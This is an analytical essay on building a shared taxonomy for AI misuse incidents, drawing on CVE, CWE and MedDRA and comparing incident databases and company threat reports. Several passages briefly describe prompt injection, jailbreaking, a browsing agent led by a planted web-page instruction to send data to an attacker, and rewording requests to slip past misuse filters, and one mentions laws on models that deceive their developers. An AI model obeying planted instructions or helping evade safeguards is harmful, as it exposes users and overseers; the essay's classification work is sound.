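# Building a shared classification scheme for AI misuse incidents

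## What is being classified, and the two older systems to learn from

People use AI systems to do harm, for instance by having a chatbot write scam messages or an image generator fake a face. AI companies record the cases they catch, researchers and volunteers collect others from the news, and some governments now require reports of the most serious ones. Each group sorts cases into its own categories. A classification scheme, or taxonomy, is a defined set of categories with rules for placing cases in them. If these groups shared one, they could combine their counts and see whether a given kind of abuse was growing.

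Existing AI incident databases and reporting systems do not share a common scheme. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents of every kind from three public databases, which differ on what counts as an incident. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that their taxonomies were incompatible and their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

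Software security and medicine faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Software security now uses two connected lists, CVE for individual flaws and CWE for kinds of flaw. Medicine uses MedDRA, a standard vocabulary for coding reports of harmful effects. All three have been running for at least about twenty years, long enough to show what works.

### An invented fraud case

Suppose a group runs fake profiles on dating sites and talks its targets into sending money. Company A's chatbot writes the messages, company B's image generator makes the faces, and an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) running on the group's own computers translates the conversations. Eventually company A bans 40 accounts and company B bans 20.

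This case is invented, but the difficulty it illustrates is real. One group held all sixty banned accounts, so they should not be counted as sixty frauds. Neither company can tell from its own records that the other has dealt with the same people, and no company has any record of the translation.

### Misuse and its neighbours

A misuse incident is an event in which a person or group uses, or tries to use, an AI system to cause harm or break rules. The definition excludes cases where the system fails by itself.

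The words "tries to use" make this definition broader than some official ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only events that lead to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near misses. Including attempts is practical for misuse because company A can read what its chatbot wrote but cannot see whether anyone paid. A scheme that required proof of harm would therefore exclude most of what AI companies know about misuse.

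"Break rules" is wider still. The rules include a company's own terms of use, so a company that tightens its terms will record more misuse even if its customers behave as before.

Malfunctions are the easiest neighbouring category to distinguish from misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an incident of November 2024 in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The harm came from the system itself, and nobody was using the chatbot to attack the student. In the invented fraud, the chatbot contributes to the harm by doing its job well. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) separates deliberate attacks and harmful use from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. That seems right, since looking for defects and working out what an opponent will try next require different records.

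People confuse misuse with vulnerabilities more often. Longpre and colleagues define a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A vulnerability can go unused for years, whereas a misuse incident is something a person does at a particular time. Yet the *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) puts prompt injection and jailbreaking under "Misuse" together with deepfakes and disinformation operations. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into text that a model will read, and jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. Both are ways to get past a defence, while deepfakes and disinformation are things people do with a system, and either kind can occur without the other. A researcher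 who finds a jailbreak and reports it has harmed no one, and the dating fraudsters may never need a jailbreak, because a request for an affectionate letter looks innocent.

Incidents involving AI agents, systems that take actions such as browsing the web or running code, are harder to classify because someone has to find out whether anyone intended the damage. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) separates misuse from other harm by the operator's intent. In one of its examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another firm's service and degrades it for other users. This is not misuse, but it would be if the operator had meant to cripple the service.

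The operator's intent does not settle every case, though. In another example from the same work, a browsing agent meets a planted instruction on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. Under the definition above, this is a misuse incident committed by the attacker, who used an AI system to cause harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* files it under benign operators, which correctly describes the operator but leaves out the attacker's intent. A better test is whether anyone steering the system, from inside or outside, meant to do harm or break rules. Without such a test, incident counts are hard to interpret. For example, the "Rogue Agents" category in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers both agents that act harmfully outside their authorised scope and agents that an adversary operates, so a rise in that category could come from more agents going wrong on their own or more people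 misusing them.

### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

Once a case counts as misuse, a record-keeper can do four different things with it.

One is to name it with an identifier, which is a unique, permanent label for one recorded thing. The label shows that the thing exists but not what kind of thing it is. If the invented fraud had the label M-0417, companies A and B could both write that label on their records, and anyone could see that the 40 accounts and the 20 belonged together, even if A filed its accounts under "fraud" and B filed its own under "fake persons".

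Sorting cases is separate from labeling them. A classification might place case M-0417 under romance fraud. If investigators later learn that the group was after passwords, they may move the case to another category, but its label will still be M-0417.

A terminology sets one standard term for each concept, so that "romance scam", "dating fraud" and "sweetheart swindle" all enter the database as the same term. This doesn't require a theory of how the kinds of fraud relate to one another.

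The last job is ranking cases with a severity score. The facts behind the score, such as the number of victims and the amount of money involved, tend to come in late. If a scheme builds severity into its categories, with one for "fraud" and another for "major fraud", a case can change category when another victim comes forward, which changes the statistics even though no new misuse has occurred.

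In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) of MITRE, a non-profit company that gives the US government technical support, argued that a field can name things long before it agrees on how to sort them. They pointed to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table. They also cited the grizzly, the Kodiak, the brown bear and the California golden bear, which zoologists once classed as separate species and now class as one. The early names were still useful.

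The argument is good, but it has a gap that Mann and Christey saw themselves. Anyone making a list has to decide how broad each entry should be. One list of animals might have an entry for "bear" and another an entry for "Kodiak bear". For software flaws, they could follow existing practice, since the security tools of the day already described flaws at roughly the same level of detail. AI misuse has no such practice to follow, and Sidhu and colleagues still list deciding when a single AI incident begins and ends as an open problem.

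### CVE, CWE and MedDRA

CVE, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, is a system of identifiers that grew out of that 1999 paper. Mann and Christey were trying to connect MITRE's own security tools and could not tell when two tools were reporting the same flaw. One weakness in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, was called "nfs-guess" in one database and "NFS file handle guessing check" in another product, while a public advisory covered it together with other flaws. One tool had 13 tests for NFS problems, one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4, so nobody could say how many flaws there were. Translating directly between *n* databases takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, or 66 for 12 databases. If every database refers to one common list, 12 tables are enough. Mann and Christey wanted each entry to have only a unique name and a description. The list opened to the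 public in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Software makers now cite CVE identifiers in their security advisories, and the US National Vulnerability Database builds on the list. More than 400 organisations in 40 countries produce the records, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. The security industry rates severity separately, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

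The classification, called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), came later. MITRE had made some rough groupings of flaws for its work on CVE, but they were too coarse to describe what commercial code-checking tools could do. In 2005, according to MITRE's *History* of the project, its staff sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities, each under its CVE name, from the bottom up into 290 types. The first release of CWE followed in 2006, seven years after the identifiers, and it has included hardware flaws since 2020. It now lists nearly 1,000 weaknesses. Its users include the makers of code-checking tools and the organisations that write CVE records. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must give the type or cause of the flaw and should use CWE to do so. The identifier itself doesn't include this information. For example, the identifier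 for the well-known Heartbleed bug, CVE-2014-0160, consists of a year and a number.

MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, is a terminology that drug companies use to report suspected reactions to the authorities. Before it existed, according to ICH's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), most European organisations combined a World Health Organization list of drug reactions with an international list of diseases. American organisations had their own pairing, and Japanese organisations had their own versions of both lists. Companies often coded a drug's clinical trials in one vocabulary and the reports that arrived after its launch in another, and every conversion risked losing or distorting data. ICH, the council through which regulators and drug makers agree on technical standards, began work on the problem in October 1994, approved a working version of MedDRA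 in July 1997 and saw the first release in March 1999. The EU, Japanese and US regulators adopted it, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025). TGA, the Australian regulator, codes each report with MedDRA terms before entering it in its database. MedDRA's terms sit in a hierarchy, but ICH's guide states that it was never meant as "a formal classification or taxonomy". MedDRA also leaves out words like "mild" and "severe" unless they are part of what a term means.

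### Where the analogy is weak

The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, and every record must name at least one product. Under the rules, two flaws get separate entries if they can be fixed independently. That test doesn't work for misuse, because there is no flaw to fix. Company A's chatbot, for example, is meant to write affectionate letters, among other things. Company A can ban accounts and restrict how the model responds to certain requests, but it cannot eliminate the fraud with a patch.

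CVE also cannot simply be extended to cover the fraudsters' tricks. Under its rules, getting round a detection method that is imperfect by nature should not count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or the particular implementation is flawed. On a plain reading, rewording a request until it gets through company A's misuse filter usually does not count.

MedDRA covers health effects in individual patients, and the patient or their doctor can usually name the medicine. In the invented fraud, no one holds the equivalent of a patient's file. Company A has accounts and messages, company B has accounts and pictures, and the victim knows about the loss but perhaps not that any AI was involved.

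Misuse also involves adversaries, who can change their methods when they are caught. The fraudsters can open new accounts after a ban, switch to another chatbot, or move all their work to open-weight models, where no company is watching. A category that describes how they work may therefore be accurate for only a few months. A rash, by contrast, looks the same after regulators give it a code. Attackers adapt in software security too, but the flaw they exploit stays in the software until someone repairs it, so its record stays accurate. People who misuse AI also hide what they are doing, so whoever classifies the case often has to infer the intent on which the definition depends.

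The largest difference may be who can report. Software makers were not keen on openness in 1999 either. Mann and Christey complained that vulnerability information was often tied to commercial interests and that many security organisations would not list the flaws their own tools covered. But outsiders can find a flaw by examining the product, and the CVE rules make use of that. If a flaw is public and the responsible organisation refuses to assign an identifier or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, have someone else assign one.

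Nobody outside company A can examine its account records in that way. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies behind the systems and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the figure covers every kind of AI incident and US securities law requires companies to disclose only what would matter to an investor. But it does show how little companies report when the duty to do so is narrow. Newer AI laws also leave out less severe incidents, such as a dating fraud. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires reports of stolen or altered model weights and loss of control when these result in death or injury, of harm from catastrophic risks, and of models that deceive their developers in ways that raise such risks. If company A chose not to disclose its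 40 accounts, there would be no rule like CVE's to let anyone else file the record in its place.

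## How AI misuse is classified today

Organisations sort AI misuse by at least four things: what caused the incident, what harm it did, what the person did with the AI, and which technical attack they used. Each is a facet, an independent question that a coder (the person or program assigning the categories) answers for every incident. Most published schemes cover one or two facets. Their designers usually had AI failures or general AI risks in mind, so some schemes fit misuse badly.

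### Sorting by cause

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which Pittaras and McGregor published in 2023, covers AI incidents of every kind. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its coders record what the system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used (such as a transformer neural network), and what technical fault caused it to fail (such as skewed data). They also mark each label "known" or "potential", so someone working from a short news story can enter a guess without presenting it as fact.

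These questions suit incidents in which a system malfunctions. In the invented fraud, a coder can say what the systems were for (writing text, making pictures) and what technology they used. The question about the technical fault has no good answer, because the chatbot and the image generator both worked. A coder might enter weak safeguards as a potential fault, but it is hard to say which safeguard should have stopped an affectionate letter. GMF could still show which types of system fraudsters prefer, but it would show little about what they did.

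MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks from published sources, has a causal taxonomy with three questions. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, coders record who was responsible (a human, an AI or other), whether it was intentional, unintentional or other, and whether it happened before deployment, after deployment or other. The invented fraud is human, intentional and after deployment. Nearly every other misuse incident has the same one of the 27 possible combinations, since intent is part of the definition of misuse. The taxonomy therefore separates misuse from malfunctions well but is almost useless for telling one kind of misuse from another.

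There are a few exceptions. Someone who corrupts a model's training data acts before deployment. And when a browsing agent obeys an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page, the people classifying the incident may disagree about whether the AI or the attacker is responsible.

### Sorting by harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published its AI Harm Framework in 2023. Coders using the framework separate tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. They record whether the harm has happened or could still happen, and classify it by type, such as harm to physical health or safety, financial loss or violations of human rights. The version in the AI Incident Database also has fields for the sector where the system was used and for the basis on which the harm affected some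 people more than others.

In the hypothetical fraud, three organizations could follow the same rules and record the harm differently. A victim's bank can record an actual financial loss. Company A sees the letters but not the payments, so it can record only a potential loss. Company B sees portraits of people who do not exist and might not identify any harm.

MIT also has a domain taxonomy, which Sidhu and colleagues class as harm-oriented. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains (23 on the AI Incident Database's page). One domain, "malicious actors and misuse", has three subdomains: disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The invented fraud clearly belongs in the last.

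Other cases are less clear because the misuse domain describes who caused the harm and why, while domains such as privacy and misinformation describe what went wrong. A false news story could be classified as misinformation or misuse, depending on whether its author meant to deceive. The coder therefore has to judge the author's intent before choosing a domain, even though MIT's causal taxonomy already records intent separately. A researcher who wants every case of false news has to search both domains.

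The OECD's 2025 reporting framework, which the OECD intends as a global benchmark, is closer to a form than to a classification. Its 29 criteria include when and where the incident happened, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the AI model and its task. Using separate fields for these is good design, since a company that knows the model but not the harm can still report the model. But nobody can count the answers in a field without an agreed list of options, and some fields, such as the incident description, are free text.

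The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another public collection. It accepts events that could cause harm as well as those that did, but only if the event "becomes public". The invented fraud would not qualify while it was recorded only in the internal files of companies A and B, but it would once either company published an account of it. AIAAIC's kinds of harm include financial and psychological harm. A romance scam causes both, so a coder who has to pick one will leave the other unrecorded.

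### Sorting by what the person did

*Generative AI Misuse*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, covers only misuse. It sorts about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024 by tactic, meaning what the person did with the AI or to it. Some tactics exploit what a system can do. They include impersonating a real person, inventing online personas ("sockpuppeting"), falsifying evidence, and scaling up work that someone would otherwise do by hand. Others attack the system itself, for example by jailbreaking it or copying the model.

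The researchers recorded goals separately from tactics. This is an advantage over a single list of harms because the same fake persona can be used in a romance scam or a political campaign. The hypothetical fraud would be classified under the tactics of sockpuppeting and scaling, with fraud as the goal.

The paper is now mostly of historical interest because its incidents came from public reports and predate the wide use of AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The closest of the 2024 tactics is probably "Scaling", but that would also apply to having a chatbot write 50 tweets.

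Security specialists use a finer division. MITRE, the non-profit that runs CVE, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Both catalogues use "tactic" more narrowly than the DeepMind paper does, to mean the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system. A "technique" is a way of achieving that aim. ATLAS techniques include prompt injection and poisoning training data.

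Most of ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, but the group in the hypothetical fraud uses AI as a tool to target a lonely person. The closest technique in ATLAS is phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up access or information. It fits poorly because the group wants money and doesn't need to break into anything.

When misuse does involve breaking into systems, sorting by technique works well. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It mapped their behaviour to known attacker tactics and techniques, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The most common use was making offensive tools such as malware, found in 67.3% of accounts. One account can count under several techniques. Network defenders can act on a figure like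 this, but they learn very little from a heading such as "cyber operations".

### The headings in company threat reports

AI companies hold the best evidence of misuse, and they publish some of it in threat reports. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven "harm areas": scams and fraud, surveillance, influence operations, cyber operations, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so the number of cases in each area does not reflect how common that kind of misuse is.

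OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) labels its cases "Scam", "Virtual targeting" and "Covert IO" (influence operations). Three of the company's later reports cover only covert influence: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). Scams also continued, although these three reports don't cover them. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August that OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia.

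Google's reports tend to classify misuse by stage of attack. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* has "Distillation" in its title and lists reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in its introduction. The May edition's title lists vulnerability exploitation, "augmented operations" and initial access. A newer edition, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page as "From Prompting to Autonomy", covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools.

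Microsoft's security researchers also describe AI-assisted attacks by method. According to Anthropic, they published a report in July 2026 on CaptiveCrunch, their name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware that relied on hijacked hotel WiFi. Anthropic describes the same method as part of the Russian espionage case in its section on cyber operations, so a reader has to know both names to connect the two accounts.

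The other three companies' headings agree on only some kinds of misuse.

| Kind of misuse | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group, titles and introductions, February and May 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence campaigns | Influence operations | Covert IO | Not named | Anthropic and OpenAI match |
| Scams | Scams and fraud | Scam | Social engineering | Anthropic and OpenAI match, Google overlaps |
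| Hacking | Cyber operations | No heading | Reconnaissance, malware development, vulnerability exploitation, initial access | One broad heading against several narrow ones |
| Surveillance | Surveillance | No heading, some of it under Covert IO | Not named | Overlap |
| Approaches to officials and analysts | No heading | Virtual targeting | Social engineering | Overlap |
| Biological misuse | Biological misuse | No heading | Not named | Anthropic only |
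| Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons development | No heading | Not named | Anthropic only |
| Copying a model | Distillation | No heading | Distillation | Anthropic and Google match |

A missing heading does not mean that a company found no such misuse. It may have published those cases elsewhere or not at all.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifications match best on influence operations. OpenAI defines these as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or aims, and Anthropic's cases fit that definition. Both companies also grade these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. The disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI placed the activity in its June report in Category One, the lowest, and Anthropic gave the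 same grade to a Kenyan operation that produced political tweets in batches of 50. Rival companies can therefore use a common measure, at least when one already exists and each can apply it to public posts.

Similar headings can cover different things. Anthropic's surveillance section includes an Iranian group that built malware and tools for stealing email, a case that would fit just as well under cyber operations. It also includes an actor who compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces, although the weapons section covers intelligence gathering for weapons programmes. A campaign linked to an Iranian opposition group appears under influence operations, even though its operators profiled people inside Iran and grouped them by city, age, political alignment and arrest history. Another operator who profiled social media users in Iran appears under surveillance.

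OpenAI's reports have the same problem. The users of one set of accounts in its June report wrote comments attacking US technology policy and also asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring "key persons" online. OpenAI describes the whole case in a report on covert influence. This suits readers who want to follow one group from start to finish, but anyone compiling surveillance statistics from the headings would miss the case.

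The schemes classify distillation very differently. Anthropic makes it a harm area and defines the illicit kind as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to copy a model's capabilities without permission. Google (2026) calls model extraction, a closely related term, "a type of corporate espionage". The 2024 DeepMind paper treats copying a model as a tactic, and ATLAS treats it as a technique. Each description is defensible, because copying a model is a method of attack and also harms the model's owner. But the choice can greatly affect totals. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 to one company's distillation campaign. If a shared count of misuse included distillation and measured it by exchanges, distillation would make up nearly all of the total.

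### The invented fraud under six schemes

Suppose six coders each receive the full facts of the invented fraud and apply a different scheme.

| Scheme | What it sorts on | Codes for the invented fraud |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Purpose, technology and technical fault | Writing text and making images; language model and image model; no clear fault |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who, intent and timing | Human; intentional; after deployment |
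| CSET harm framework | Harm | Financial loss that has happened |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Kind of risk | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| DeepMind tactics | What the person did with the AI | Sockpuppeting; scaling |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | Phishing, as the nearest fit |

The codes do not contradict one another, and someone who had all six would know quite a lot about the case. But when each organisation uses a different scheme and publishes only its totals, the same incident can be counted more than once. If company A reports it as a possible financial loss and company B reports it as a case of sockpuppeting, a reader who adds their totals will count two incidents.

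A shared label for the case, such as M-0417, would remove the double count, but the organisations still could not merge their totals. Suppose two organisations code the same 100 incidents. One sorts them by harm and finds 40 with financial loss, while the other sorts them by kind of misuse and finds 30 frauds. Based on these totals, the number of frauds that led to financial loss could be anything from 0 to 30. To find the actual number, the organisations would have to compare both codes for each incident.

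The obvious remedy is a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another. This works when each category in one scheme fits wholly inside a category of the other. Most of Anthropic's harm areas fit inside subdomains of MIT's misuse domain. Influence operations and surveillance go into the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence. Cyber operations, biological misuse and conventional weapons go into the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and scams go into the subdomain for fraud. Distillation does not clearly fit any of these three subdomains and would probably have to go under MIT's privacy and security domain.

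That mapping works in only one direction. A count of 50 cases in MIT's subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons cannot be split back into hacking, biology and missiles. CSET's "financial loss" does not map neatly in either direction, since it could come from a scam, a hacker's ransom demand or a faulty trading program that nobody misused. Mapping also cannot supply missing facts, so if company B never asked whether anyone lost money, converting its categories to CSET's will not reveal it.

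In practice, coders do not have the full facts either. Anthropic's report includes a real case much like the invented one. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to pose as people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps look authentic, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. Anthropic found that the deception and the payments could not be seen in any single conversation, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app.

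A coder with only those conversations might have found no misuse, and a coder at the image company might have seen only someone editing portraits. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies, which could then recognise their own part in the case. If each company had only published a count under its own scheme, nobody could have reconstructed the operation from those counts.

Scammers also combine methods that a classification scheme may list separately. OpenAI's February report describes one operation as a romance and task scam, which drew Indonesian men in with a fake dating service and then made them pay for a series of "missions". The Poipet operation in TechRadar's account ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. If one company records only the main type of scam and another records every type, their figures for romance fraud will differ even if they saw the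 same operations.

### One scheme or several

The AI Incident Database hosts CSET's framework, GMF and the MIT taxonomies side by side and leaves responsibility for each with its contributors. Under its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should not largely duplicate an existing one, should have definitions clear enough to settle disputes about classification, and ideally should map to the other major schemes.

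According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database's approach assumes that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. They also argue that having several taxonomies is useful because each covers a different question. They consider conflicting definitions of an incident a more serious problem than conflicting taxonomies, because definitions determine legal duties and someone eventually has to reconcile them. A record of why an incident happened and a record of whom it hurt don't need to be reconciled.

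The stronger reason to keep several taxonomies is that they cover different questions. GMF and CSET's framework describe different facets of an incident, and dropping either would lose information. Reasonable disagreement is a weaker reason. If two coders disagree about whether the invented fraud caused a financial loss, giving each a separate taxonomy hides the disagreement. It would be better to write a clearer rule, or to record both answers to the same question so that others can see how often coders differ.

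A practical objection is that, according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the full database. The database's policy states a preference for taxonomies that already cover all the incidents they apply to, but does not require it.

Partial coverage is a bigger problem when there are several taxonomies. Suppose a database holds 1,000 incidents, and coders have applied a taxonomy of methods to 400 of them and a taxonomy of harms to 300. A researcher who wants to know which methods lead to which harms could use only the incidents with both sets of codes. If the coders chose incidents independently and at random, there would be only about 120 of these. But coders may well prefer recent or well-documented cases, so these incidents might not resemble the rest. Each new taxonomy adds another question the database could answer, but also adds work for its coders.

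Supporters of several taxonomies can fairly attribute this to a shortage of labour, which automated coding may ease. MIT's AI Incident Tracker already applies both MIT taxonomies to recorded incidents. But faster coding would not supply facts missing from the reports or make companies use any of these schemes on their own records.

Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a taxonomy can give every incident exactly one place without its categories becoming too coarse to be informative. Anthropic's seven harm areas suggest that this is difficult even inside one company. If each case must have one heading, malware built to spy on dissidents has to be counted as either hacking or surveillance, and the count for the other will be too low.

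A shared scheme could use a few facets instead of a single list. Organisations would record facets such as the harm, what the person did and what the AI contributed for every incident, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. CSET, MITRE and others could then add their own codes to the same records. Malware built to spy on dissidents would be recorded as hacking in one field and surveillance in another. This would take less work than applying every taxonomy to every case, and researchers could still compare figures across companies.

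Software security already works roughly like this. Researchers can combine CVE identifiers, CWE codes and severity scores because all three refer to the same flaw. Companies A and B have no shared record of the hypothetical fraud.

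## What counts as one incident

Before companies A and B can share a record, they have to agree on a unit of record, meaning what counts as one entry. The hypothetical fraud is 60 entries if they count accounts, two if they count company reports, and one if they count operations.

The choice of what to count can reverse a trend. Suppose that next year three smaller groups replace the dating fraudsters, and each has ten accounts banned. The number of banned accounts falls from 60 to 30, while the number of operations rises from one to three.

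Published cases vary just as much in what they cover. The AI Incident Database has a page on an influence campaign in which Facebook removed 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts. The campaign could be one entry or, if each removal is counted separately, 927. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) is a single case study, but it covers several networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

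### How CVE counts software flaws

CVE's counting rules used to depend on classification. Two flaws in the same version of a product shared an identifier if they were of the same type and got separate ones otherwise. HSSEDI, a research institute working for the US Department of Homeland Security, proposed dropping this rule in *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016). Security specialists had never agreed whether a "type" meant the cause of a flaw, its impact or the method of attack, and identifying the type took a lot of research.

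AI misuse would have the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group, very likely the one in Poipet, that ran four kinds of scam. If each category produced its own record, a classification with a heading for each kind would count four incidents, and one with a single heading for scams would count one. It is safer to decide how many incidents there are before classifying them.

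HSSEDI's replacement was to ask whether flaws are "independently fixable", which it expected to cut processing time by about 10%. Under the CVE Program's current rules, an organisation that assigns identifiers has to settle three main questions:

1. Can someone fix one flaw without fixing the other? If so, each flaw gets its own identifier. If the organisation cannot tell, it assigns a single one.
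2. Does one flaw occur only because of another? Sometimes a program writes past the end of its memory only when a number has already grown too large for its storage space. These two conditions count as one vulnerability.
3. Does the flaw affect several products? If they share the faulty code, they share an identifier. If they don't, or if the organisation cannot tell, each product gets its own.

By default, doubt about the flaws leads to fewer entries, while doubt about the products leads to more. HSSEDI recognised that the second default would create duplicates and that people would waste time on flaws they had already dealt with. It accepted this because researching who shared code with whom was delaying new identifiers.

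People still disagree about the central phrase. The security company Semgrep, in *The CVE program's new rules*, calls the phrase's definition "too vague". The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, in its *CVE criteria*, takes the phrase to mean that a change to the affected product itself could fix the flaw. That reading helps decide whether a flaw deserves an entry, but not whether two flaws are the same. The CVE rules list the interpretation of the phrase among the matters that call for judgment. CVE has managed with an imprecise test partly because it has a procedure for correcting mistakes.

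### Merging and splitting entries

If one flaw has ended up with two identifiers, someone has to choose which survives. MITRE's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, last updated in 2018, gives an order of preference:

1. Keep the identifier that people cite most, judged roughly by search-engine results.
2. If they are about equal, keep the one that the most authoritative source uses. The software's maker ranks first, then a coordinator, then a researcher.
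3. If that doesn't settle it, keep the one that has been public longest.
4. If they are still equal, keep the one with the smallest number.

The rejected identifier stays in the list, marked as such, with a pointer to the one that replaced it, so anyone who finds it in an old report can still reach the right entry.

When an entry is split, the original identifier stays with the flaw that people most often associate with it or, if that is unclear, with the most severe flaw. The other flaws get new identifiers, and notes link the old and new entries to each other. When there is too little information to decide whether two entries match, MITRE allows a note that one "may be the same as" the other.

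The current rules are looser. They require an explanation for every rejected entry, but for deciding which entry to keep, they only give factors to consider, such as publication date and public use. The older list seems a better model for AI misuse, because rival companies are less likely to argue over a fixed order. Its second step would need to change, though, because no company has the authority over a fraud that a software maker has over its own product.

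### Incidents, issues and variants

Two years after its launch, the AI Incident Database had a backlog of reports that its editors could neither accept nor comfortably reject. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors were waiting for a known misidentification before they recorded an incident.

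The proposed solution defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected, so editors could file the checkpoint reports as issues. A variant is an incident with the same causes and AI systems as a known one, and similar harms. If the checkpoint system misidentified a hundred people, editors could file the later cases as variants of the first without investigating each from the beginning. An identifier such as AIID:52.3 would mark a variant of incident 52.

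Variants work well for a faulty system that repeats the same mistake, but less well for misuse. Romance scams run by two unrelated gangs using the same chatbot could meet all three conditions, while scams run by one gang that switches chatbots would fail the condition about systems. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) partly addresses this by letting editors open a new incident when a variant would obscure distinct actors. For misuse, editors should do this by default.

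The database's editors have had particular trouble with long campaigns. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some had no clear beginning or end. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, received enough coverage for its own entry. Other Russian disinformation appears in the database only as broad campaigns, partly because journalists had merged separate events into one story and left out the details.

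Under the 2026 guide, editors may create entries for both a campaign and one event within it if each entry is useful on its own, but they should not create one for every post or target. This helps a reader looking for the Zelenska video, but anyone who adds up all the entries counts the video twice. A misuse scheme that copied this rule would need to mark which entries belong to a larger one, so that analysts could count only one level at a time.

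### Choosing a unit for misuse

AI companies could count at least seven things.

| Unit | Count for the invented fraud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All requests in the two companies' logs, and none for the translation | A talkative fraudster outweighs a successful one |
| Conversation | All chats in the logs | One chat may look innocent |
| Account | 60 | Bans can lead people to open more |
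| Company report | 2 | Each company that notices the fraud adds one |
| Operation | 1 | Someone has to investigate |
| Actor | 1 | Unrelated schemes by one group become one entry |
| Victim | Unknown to A and B | Some misuse has no countable victims |

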